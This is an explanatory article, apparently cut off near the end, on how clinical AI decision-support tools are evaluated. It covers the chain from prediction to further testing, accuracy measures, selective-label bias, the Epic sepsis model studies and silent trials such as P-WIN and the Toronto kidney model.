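# How clinical AI decision support is tested in live care, and what it does to referrals and further testing

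## What clinical decision support does, from prediction to further test

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they decide on that patient's care. Hospitals have long used programs that warn a doctor when two drugs interact or remind a practice that a patient is due for a vaccination, and most of these follow rules that a person wrote. AI decision support adds a model, a program that has learned from many past patients' data which patterns tend to go with which outcomes. Its output is often a number, such as a 12% chance of a given illness, but it can also be a label, a mark on a scan or a sentence of advice.

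Such software is now common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI of some kind. About 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. The most common use, at 73%, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations, which counts as decision support only if the software also advises on care.

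A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it, usually by ordering a test, making a referral or starting a treatment, and that action does some good. For this reason, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should start from the health outcome they want and work backward to the model.

### The main kinds of tool

Risk alerts use the diagnoses, drugs, blood results, pulse and blood pressure recorded in a patient's electronic health record. Every hour, a model might recalculate the chance that a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and message a nurse if that chance passes a set level. Other tools report much less often. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of tools in family practice and similar settings. In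 one study, clinicians received a report every three months with each child's predicted risk of an asthma attack over the coming year.

Signal readers analyze the output of a sensor. The best-known example is software for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Some programs identify abnormal rhythms, which a trained person can also do. Newer models look for structural heart disease (faults in the heart's muscle, valves or chambers), which human experts cannot identify from an ECG alone. The usual test for these faults is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Joshi and colleagues report that ECGs are ten times as common as echocardiograms and cost a twentieth as much. A model that could use ECGs to pick out the patients who should have an echocardiogram would therefore turn a cheap, routine test into a screening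 tool.

Image-reading software works on X-rays, CT scans, photographs and microscope slides. It may outline a suspected lung nodule for the radiologist or produce its own assessment. In another study that Naye and colleagues reviewed, staff photographed the retinas of diabetic patients during an ordinary clinic visit, and the software graded the damage and recommended whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

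A queue prioritiser may use the same kind of image analysis only to reorder the radiologist's list. If it detects signs of bleeding in a head scan, it moves that scan up. The radiologist would have read the scan anyway, so the direct effect is a shorter wait for that patient and a longer one for the patients who move down.

A language model might check a referral letter for missing information, compare a scan request with guidelines, or search a note for an abnormal result that nobody has followed up. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a randomised trial at a large academic cancer centre, closely related models read the written reports of scans, picked out patients whose treatment was likely to change soon, and triggered emails to their oncologists about clinical trials those patients might join. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues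 (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that tools that write free text can give different answers to the same query on different occasions, which makes it hard to specify in a trial protocol exactly what the trial is testing.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of these tools as medical devices. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program for health professionals falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support the professional's judgement without directing it, and it must let the professional check the basis of its advice. None of these conditions concerns whether the program improves patients' health. Image readers and ECG software therefore count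 as devices, and so do alarms for sepsis or stroke, because a clinician in an emergency has little time to check the basis of the alarm. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

### One patient through the chain

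Anna Berg, an invented patient, is 67 and sees her family doctor because she is tired. Neither she nor her doctor knows yet that her heart's main chamber pumps out only 35% of its blood with each beat. This share, called the ejection fraction, is more than half in a healthy heart.

A nurse records an ECG, and the machine sends the tracing to the hospital's server. A badly placed electrode or a failed transfer would stop the process here. The model reads the tracing and returns a score of 0.31 for low ejection fraction. The score alone doesn't trigger any action, but the hospital has chosen a threshold of 0.25, and any score above it produces an alert. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes many prediction models entering care this way, with a protocol that ties a particular action to one side of a threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would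 catch more patients with low ejection fraction but also produce more false alarms.

Anna's doctor receives the alert as an email advising her to consider ordering an echocardiogram. The wording follows a real American trial of such a tool. In that trial, which Naye and colleagues describe, clinicians also received a weekly reminder if they had not acted on a positive result. The doctor can decline, and she may have information the model lacks, for instance if Anna had a normal echocardiogram at another hospital last month. She knows of no such scan, and she orders one.

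Anna then waits five weeks, arranges a lift and attends. A sonographer performs the scan, a cardiologist reports an ejection fraction of 35%, and the doctor prescribes drugs for heart failure. Anna may keep taking them, or stop after two weeks because they make her dizzy. She may or may not be admitted to hospital over the following years.

Anna's neighbour gets the same alert on the same day, but his heart is healthy. He waits as long as Anna did for the same scan, an echocardiogram. The result is normal except for a slightly wide aorta, and the cardiologist suggests a CT scan to measure it. Downstream testing means the scans, blood tests, consultations and procedures that follow from an AI output. It includes Anna's useful echocardiogram as well as her neighbour's two scans.

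| Step | Who controls it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | Nurse or technician; hospital IT staff | Time-stamped tracing |
| Model produces a score | Developer who built it; hospital that runs it | Score and model version, if the hospital keeps the log |
| Threshold turns the score into an alert | Developer or hospital committee | The setting in force and the message sent |
| Clinician sees the alert | Clinician | At best, a sign that someone opened it |
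| Clinician orders a test or refers | Clinician, sometimes also an insurer | Order or referral letter |
| Patient attends | Patient; the clinic that offers the appointment | Attendance record |
| Specialist makes a diagnosis | Sonographer and cardiologist | Scan report and diagnosis code |
| Treatment changes | Clinician and patient | Prescription; pharmacy record |
| Health improves or does not | Nobody entirely | Later admissions, deaths, symptom questionnaires |

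Records are thinnest for the middle steps, where a doctor reads an alert and decides whether to act on it. A doctor who considers an alert and sensibly rejects it may leave the same record as one who never looked. Researchers can tell the two apart only by asking for a reason at the time or interviewing clinicians afterwards. None of the 11 studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. The last step is hard to track because much of it happens months later and elsewhere, so a hospital that looks only at its own files will miss a patient who moved away or died at home.

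Some tools set off only part of this sequence. A queue prioritiser works on tests that have already been done, while a program that checks scan requests acts before the scan and may prevent it.

### Accuracy in one small table

Suppose the practice runs the ECG tool on 200 patients and gives them all an echocardiogram to find out who has a weak heart.

| | Weak heart | Normal heart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
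| Alert | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| No alert | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 171 of 190, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 8 of 27, or about 30%. A patient flagged at this practice probably has a normal heart, even though the sensitivity and specificity sound high, because so many more patients have normal hearts that false alerts outnumber true ones.

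All three figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 10 × 190 = 1,900 such pairs. In 8 × 171 = 1,368 of them, only the patient with the weak heart got an alert, so the model ranked the pair correctly. In 2 × 19 = 38, only the patient without one got an alert, so the model ranked the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 494, both patients fell on the same side of the threshold, so ordering them requires their scores. If the model ranked half of those pairs correctly, the AUROC would be (1,368 + 247) ÷ 1,900, or 0.85.

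The cancer-centre models in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* processed 38,573 scan reports, 9.5% of which were followed by a new drug treatment plan within 30 days. The models predicted these new plans with an AUROC of 0.85. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against positive predictive value, sensitivity was 52%, specificity 90% and positive predictive value 35%, so about two in three reports above the threshold were not followed by a new plan within 30 days.

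Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a different group of 200 patients, all of whom already had an echocardiogram because a doctor suspected a problem, 50 might have weak hearts. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would flag 40 of those 50 and 15 of the other 150, for a positive predictive value of 73%. Joshi and colleagues raise this problem for ECG models, which developers can check only on patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram. The predictive value in those patients may not hold for everyone who has an ECG. Running the model only on patients already booked for an echocardiogram would remove the mismatch and might spare some of them the scan, but it would not find the people doctors are missing.

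Yield is the share of tests performed that find the condition sought, and it depends on every step from prediction to test. The earlier example assumed that all of the first 200 patients get a scan. If instead the doctors respond to the 27 alerts by ordering 20 echocardiograms, 18 patients attend, and 6 of those have weak hearts, the yield is 6 of 18, or 33%. The alerts have then led to a diagnosis for 6 of the 10 people with weak hearts, although the tool flagged 8. A high yield does not guarantee a good programme. If the doctors had ordered scans for only the three most obviously ill patients and all three had weak hearts, the yield would have been 100%, but seven people with weak hearts would have remained undiagnosed.

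### The order of evidence

Researchers usually test a tool in stages, and each stage covers more of the chain from prediction to further test. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) divides a working system into four parts: the model, the data pipeline that feeds it, the screen or message that shows people its output, and the clinical routine around it.

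A retrospective study needs only the model and existing patient records. It tests whether the model can tell patients who had the condition from those who did not. Some schemes, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, add a second test on records from other places and later years before the model is used in live care.

The next stage is the silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but clinicians do not see its output. This stage adds a test of the data pipeline and shows whether the model still works on current patients and data.

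In a live study, clinicians see the output and can act on it, so all four parts are involved. Van der Vegt and colleagues place a small pilot before a large trial, preferably one that assigns the tool at random. The live study tests whether the tool changes care and, ideally, whether it changes health.

Monitoring starts once the tool is in routine use, to check whether it keeps working. Fosset and colleagues separate the model's technical performance from the health of the patients exposed to it, because one can change without the other. For example, a model may stay just as accurate while clinicians gradually stop acting on its alerts. Tracking patients' health can reveal that something has changed, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the tool was the cause.

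Far more tools enter this sequence than finish it. van der Vegt and colleagues cite a review that found 45 AI decision-support systems in routine use over ten years, compared with more than 15,000 research papers on AI in healthcare in 2020 alone. Those counts are several years old, and hospitals have bought a great deal of software since, but there is still little published research on how clinical AI fares after development. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of this. They included 18 studies, only some of which followed a tool in live use, and the live evidence was weighted towards radiology.

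## Why accuracy on past records does not show that patients benefit

Because so few tools get past the retrospective stage, hospitals often have little evidence beyond a model's accuracy on old records. A tool can be highly accurate on those records without helping patients, partly because of the data themselves.

### Live data differ from training data

A developer usually trains a model on one set of records and tests it on records held back from that set. The hospital that installs the model has different patients and machines, and records data differently. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes one common form of this problem, covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but similar patients still have similar outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 70 and 20% of older ones. If a tenth of the test patients are over 70, its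 overall error rate is 6.5%. In a hospital where six in ten patients are over 70, its error rate is 14%.

Technical differences matter too. Joshi and colleagues report that a kidney model for infants deteriorated on live data, partly because of differences in format. Live data can also be missing when the model needs them. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, at four American health systems. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count result yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met its definition within the first hour and without a blood count result, so they had no reliable score before then.

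Each of the four health systems had tuned the model to its own past patients, but the threshold score for detecting 60% of sepsis cases was still 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that uses another's threshold may get very different results.

### Past labels exist only for patients whom clinicians chose to test

A model for detecting weak hearts can be trained only on patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, and doctors don't choose those patients at random. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least the 1980s.

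More data of the same kind does not make up for patients who were never tested. The developers of EchoNext, a model that looks for structural heart disease, had over a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from more than 230,000 patients. But *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* points out that access, cost and referral habits affect who gets an echocardiogram. People who never had one are missing from the data, however many pairs it contains. Counting them as healthy does not solve the problem either, because, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns, a negative label on an untested patient may record only that nobody did the test.

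Measured accuracy can change greatly when some people don't get a confirmatory test, even without AI. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* examined ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves. Not everyone who screened negative had a confirmatory scan, so some missed cases were not counted. Measured against one expert's readings, sensitivity was 78.8% among people with complete results and 55.6% after a statistical correction for those without them.

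Selective testing can make a model look better than it is and, worse, can train it to rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones. The invented figures below show how this could happen with 1,000 patients who have a normal ECG and 1,000 who have a mildly abnormal one. Doctors test half of the patients with an abnormal ECG because of that result. They test very few of those with a normal ECG, mostly people with worrying symptoms or blood results.

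| | Normal ECG | Mildly abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a blocked artery | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Among those tested | 40 of 60 (67%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| Among those not tested | 10 of 940 (1%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs and results of tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk than an abnormal one. This pattern holds among tested patients but not among the untested people a screening tool is meant for.

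Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real records. They further trained three existing ECG models on emergency patients at an American hospital who had cardiac catheterisation, to predict which of them would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. In catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Among these patients, the models' AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.77, which many developers would consider respectable. The researchers then applied the models to about 66,000 emergency visits after which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

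Some loss of accuracy was likely anyway, because the two outcomes differ and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a blockage that doctors missed. But a change of outcome alone would not obviously reverse the ranking, and a second experiment supports the selection explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on different heart conditions, using records from a Chinese hospital where every patient had the artery test. Models trained on heart attacks, including kinds that usually show on an ECG, scored 0.68 to 0.71 in the untested Americans. A model trained on unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Among the tenth of patients this model scored lowest, 34% had a cardiac event, compared with 6% among the tenth it scored highest.

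### Prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

Patients whom doctors send for a test are also more likely to have the condition. *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction Using an Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* included only emergency patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, and 11.7% of them had a weak heart. The percentage would probably be lower among all patients who have an ECG. Suppose doctors use a tool with a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1% on 10,000 patients from each population.

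| | 2% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 145 | 724 |
| False alerts | 1,068 | 981 |
| Missed cases | 55 | 276 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 42% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because most patients are healthy in both populations, but the number of true alerts falls by four-fifths. The same result follows from the odds. A sick patient is 72.4 ÷ 10.9, or about 6.6, times as likely as a healthy one to set off the alert, so an alert multiplies the odds of illness by 6.6. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 0.74 to 1, which is a 42% chance of illness, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 0.14 to 1, which is a 12% chance.

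A paper that reports only sensitivity and specificity therefore omits what a clinic most needs to know. Those two figures may also change in practice, because the patients doctors refer often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI and found that only 15.9% covered measures such as predictive values or calibration (how well predicted risk matches actual risk).

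For a tool that updates its score all day, prevalence also depends on the length of time considered. Sepsis at some point during a hospital stay is much more common than sepsis in the next eight hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's second model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing clinicians the scores. They got an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score. When they checked hour by hour whether the score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. Doing so might have improved both results.

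### The model may flag what clinicians already knew, or flag it too late

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known example of a tool that performed worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases and produced alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

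Much of the gap came from how Epic defined a case of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. Its training does not reward finding the cases doctors overlook, where it could help most. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient for infection could raise that patient's score.

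*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such late predictions. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
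|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that doctors suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a chemical that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data, so some loss of accuracy is expected. But a score of 0.47 means that, before doctors had acted, the model could not distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't.

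Epic released its second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new version's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%.

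Clinicians were seeing the alerts, which casts some doubt on these results. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was not large. The study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

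An alert can also arrive before the official onset of sepsis and still be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition many developers use to train their models. In Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, the correct alerts came a median of two hours before that point, which would be about five hours after the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

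### A correct flag helps only if someone acts and the action works

The benefit of a tool can be written as a product:

Benefit = patients correctly flagged × share whose care changes because of the flag × average gain from that change

In the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 patients have the condition, and the tool correctly flags 145 of them. If care stays the same for 80% of those 145, because their doctors already suspected the illness or ignored the alert, it changes for the other 29. If that change prevents one death in every 20 patients, the tool prevents 1.45 deaths. The table shows how this result varies when one or two of the factors change.

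| | Correctly flagged | Share whose care changes | Deaths prevented per patient whose care changes | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 145 | 20% | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Model finds every case | 200 | 20% | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Doctors change care twice as often | 145 | 40% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Model finds every case but rarely changes care | 200 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Model finds every case but the treatment does nothing | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

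In this example, persuading doctors to act on the alerts they already get would help patients more than making the model perfect. Even a perfect model can't help if the treatment doesn't work, or if the wait for a follow-up scan is so long that the early warning is wasted. If doctors act on a tenth of the 1,068 false alerts, about 107 people without the condition will get tests or treatment they don't need, and any harm to them must be subtracted from the benefit to other patients.

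*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* allows a rough estimate of the second factor, the share of correctly flagged patients whose care could change, for the first version of Epic's model. The model correctly flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics. If only those 183 stood to gain, alerts could have changed care for at most 22% of the correctly flagged patients, and the hospital would have had to deal with 38 flagged stays for each one. The true share could be higher, because some of the other 660 might have received antibiotics a little sooner, or lower, because clinicians would surely have ignored some of the 183 alerts.

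Researchers can get the first factor from old records and, with some work, a guess at the second. They can rarely get the third, because they would need to know how the same patients would have fared under different care.

Accuracy can be a poor guide to patient benefit even after a tool goes live. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that some models harm patients and still predict well. For example, a model might predict that certain cancer patients will do badly after radiotherapy, leading doctors to withhold it. If the radiotherapy would have helped, those patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and their early deaths make the model look highly accurate.

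A tool that works can look inaccurate once it is in use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of cardiac arrest, and nurses who see the warning prevent half of the 200 expected arrests. Only 10% of the patients then have one, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. The same paper shows that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed how often the outcome occurs, and it calls such models useless for decision making. That conclusion applies to predictions of future events, but not to a tool that detects something already present, such as Anna Berg's weak heart, because her ejection fraction on the day of the ECG is the same whether or not her doctor gets an alert.

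### Testing AI as an intervention

Joshi and colleagues conclude from problems like these that developers should treat a clinical AI tool as an intervention, much like a drug. This means estimating its causal effect, which is the difference between what happens to patients with the tool and what would have happened without it. AUROC cannot measure this effect because it does not compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to test tools prospectively against the health outcomes that matter, ideally in randomised trials.

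They also recommend making more use of old records before a trial starts. One method is off-policy evaluation, which estimates what would have happened if doctors had followed the model's advice. A simple version finds past patients whose doctors did what the model would have recommended, and compares them with similar patients whose doctors did something else. But if doctors had reasons for their choices that were never recorded, patients who look similar in the records may differ in ways nobody can correct for.

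The main reply to the causal argument is that randomised trials are slow and expensive, nobody can run one for every model, and a retrospective test is a cheap way to reject bad ones. Joshi and colleagues largely agree, writing that a careful look at the differences between patient groups could have saved the infant kidney project time and money before it reached live testing. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model and the work that exposed the backwards ECG models were both retrospective. A model that correctly flags almost nobody cannot do much good, whatever clinicians do next, because one factor in the product is close to zero. A good retrospective result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because it does not establish the other two factors.

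Rejecting a model because of poor accuracy on past records can also be a mistake. In Becker's Hospital Review's article on the 2024 study, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations using the same model in different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. This is possible in principle, because a mediocre model in a hospital that responds quickly to every alert might do more good than an excellent one that staff ignore.

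Better statistics can make tests on past records more trustworthy, within limits. Ulichney and Coston propose a way to estimate a model's error in a new hospital before anyone installs it. Their method corrects both for differences in the mix of patients and for the fact that doctors test only some patients. It does this partly by weighting each tested patient. If patients of a certain type are twice as common in the new hospital, and doctors at the old one tested only a quarter of them, each tested patient of that type counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. In experiments on intensive-care records, the full method came closer to the true error than methods that make only one of the corrections.

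It assumes, however, that doctors chose effectively at random whom to test among patients with similar recorded data. Nobody can verify this from the data, and it is false in the ECG example, because doctors were responding to symptoms that were not in the model's input. Schubert and colleagues tried a related kind of weighting in a simulation. The ranking still reversed when the weights used only the model's own input. Adding the hidden clinical information to the weights prevented the reversal, but a developer working from real records may not have that information.

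### How many authorised devices have been tested on patients' health

Few manufacturers have registered trials that go beyond accuracy. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered clinical trial, and four of those trials were retrospective. Three of the 34 trials had a patient-centred primary endpoint (the main result a trial sets out to measure). The researchers classed deaths, serious illness, hospital admissions, quality of life, symptoms and ability to carry out daily activities as patient-centred. Another 28 trials measured accuracy or another stand-in for health, and three measured processes such as the speed of work.

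Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but generally does not have to run a new trial. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and only three of the 34 trials.

The figure of three counts devices with a registered trial that aimed to measure patients' health, whether or not those patients did better. It is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in FDA's summaries of each device, some of which they could not open, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university began after a product went on sale. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the authorised devices would still have no such trial. The researchers had no comparison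 group of devices without AI, which may have equally little evidence.

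## Silent trials: running the tool without showing its output

A hospital that doubts a developer's figures can run a silent trial on its own patients. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes this as building the system into the hospital's working routines without affecting care. The hospital can then find faults in the model or its data before a bad prediction harms anyone.

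### How a silent trial works

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026, *P-WIN deployment*) ran the P-WIN model silently for three months at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN warns of sudden deterioration in children's intensive care by estimating the chance that a patient will soon need resuscitation, a machine to take over from the heart and lungs, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube.

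Researchers first freeze the model by fixing its version, inputs and alert threshold. If any of these changes partway through, the results mix data from different versions of the tool. Tweedy and colleagues kept the threshold that had caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022. They also set the system to suppress further alerts about a patient for 12 hours after each one. Some researchers use the silent period to adjust the threshold, as *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes, but they then need to test the adjusted version on new patients.

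The next step is to connect the model to live data and hide its output. Every 30 minutes, P-WIN's software collected drug records, laboratory results and bedside measurements from the health record and calculated each patient's risk. It stored the predictions on a research server and sent nothing back to the record, where doctors or nurses might have seen it. Researchers need to log the time of each prediction as well as the score so they can later work out whether an alert came before or after the patient deteriorated.

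Researchers then use a source independent of the model to establish what happened to each patient. In Philadelphia, they used a cardiac arrest database, an intensive care registry and medication records. They counted an event as detected if an alert came between one and 24 hours before it. If the diagnosis requires judgement, the people making it should not know the model's score.

Finally, they compare the results with limits they set in advance. A hospital might decide to drop a tool that catches fewer than 70% of events or produces more than one alert per patient every four days. Without such limits, people can easily justify a disappointing result afterwards. Limits are useful after launch too, and *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whose performance falls outside them.

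### What the hidden output can reveal

P-WIN detected 73% of the 99 events, while an older warning tool based on fixed rules detected 39%. Staff met twice a day to name the patients they thought most likely to deteriorate, and they had named the patient before 23% of the events.

| Measure | Result for P-WIN |
|---|---|
| Missing data | Some requests to the health record failed, and the software reused the last stored values where it had them |
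| Delay | A median of 8 minutes to collect the data and calculate the risks; 0.4% of runs took over 30 minutes |
| Alert volume | 0.21 alerts per patient per day |
| Calibration | Moderate; the model overestimated the higher risks |
| Subgroups | Detected 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients |
| Lead time | The earliest alert came a median of 15 hours before the event |

The gap between white and Black patients could be due to chance, because only 15 Black patients had an event. But it is large enough that a hospital should want more data before switching the alerts on.

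The lead time overstates the model's ability to predict when an event will happen. Some patients set off an alert about every 12 hours for three days before their first event. For these patients, the earliest alert in the final 24 hours will fall 12 to 24 hours before the event, even if the alerts are unrelated to its timing. P-WIN was also weaker on new arrivals. The events it missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it detected.

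Hospitals also want to know how often the alert would have come before clinicians acted. For a sepsis tool, researchers can compare the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic order. P-WIN's events are emergency actions by clinicians, so every detected event had an alert at least an hour before the action. Staff may already have been worried about the patient before the alert, though. The meetings are the best available evidence of what staff suspected, but a nurse can be worried about a patient whom nobody names in a meeting.

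### From an alert rate to a workload

A rate of 0.21 alerts per patient per day sounds low, but the Philadelphia unit usually had about 96 patients.

Alerts per day = 96 × 0.21 ≈ 20

If eight doctors covered the unit by day and another eight by night, each would get about 1.3 alerts per shift (20 ÷ 16). Only 4% of P-WIN's alerts came between one and 24 hours before an event, so each doctor would get a correct alert about once every 20 shifts.

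Suppose doctors respond to 10% of alerts by ordering a heart ultrasound they would not otherwise have ordered. The unit gets about 141 alerts a week, so this would mean about 14 extra scans each week.

| Assumed share of alerts that lead to an extra scan | Extra scans per week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 30% | 42 |

The trial estimates the number of alerts fairly precisely. Its margin of error for the alert rate, 0.18 to 0.23, corresponds to 121 to 155 alerts a week. The true total may be somewhat higher, because the published rate weights short and long stays equally, and patients who stay for weeks may set off more alerts. The number of scans depends far more on the response rate, which is purely an assumption.

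### The kidney model that failed on a file format

The best-documented failure in a silent trial comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where researchers built a model to predict from an ultrasound scan whether a child with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often goes away by itself, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. To find out which infants do, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every few months for several years, and some infants also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter.

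In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) began with 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, counting a kidney once per scan. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, they ran it silently on 523 kidneys from 150 patients. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

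The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment.

Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero brought it to 0.57, and setting every side to zero brought it to 0.54, so neither variable explained much of the collapse in performance.

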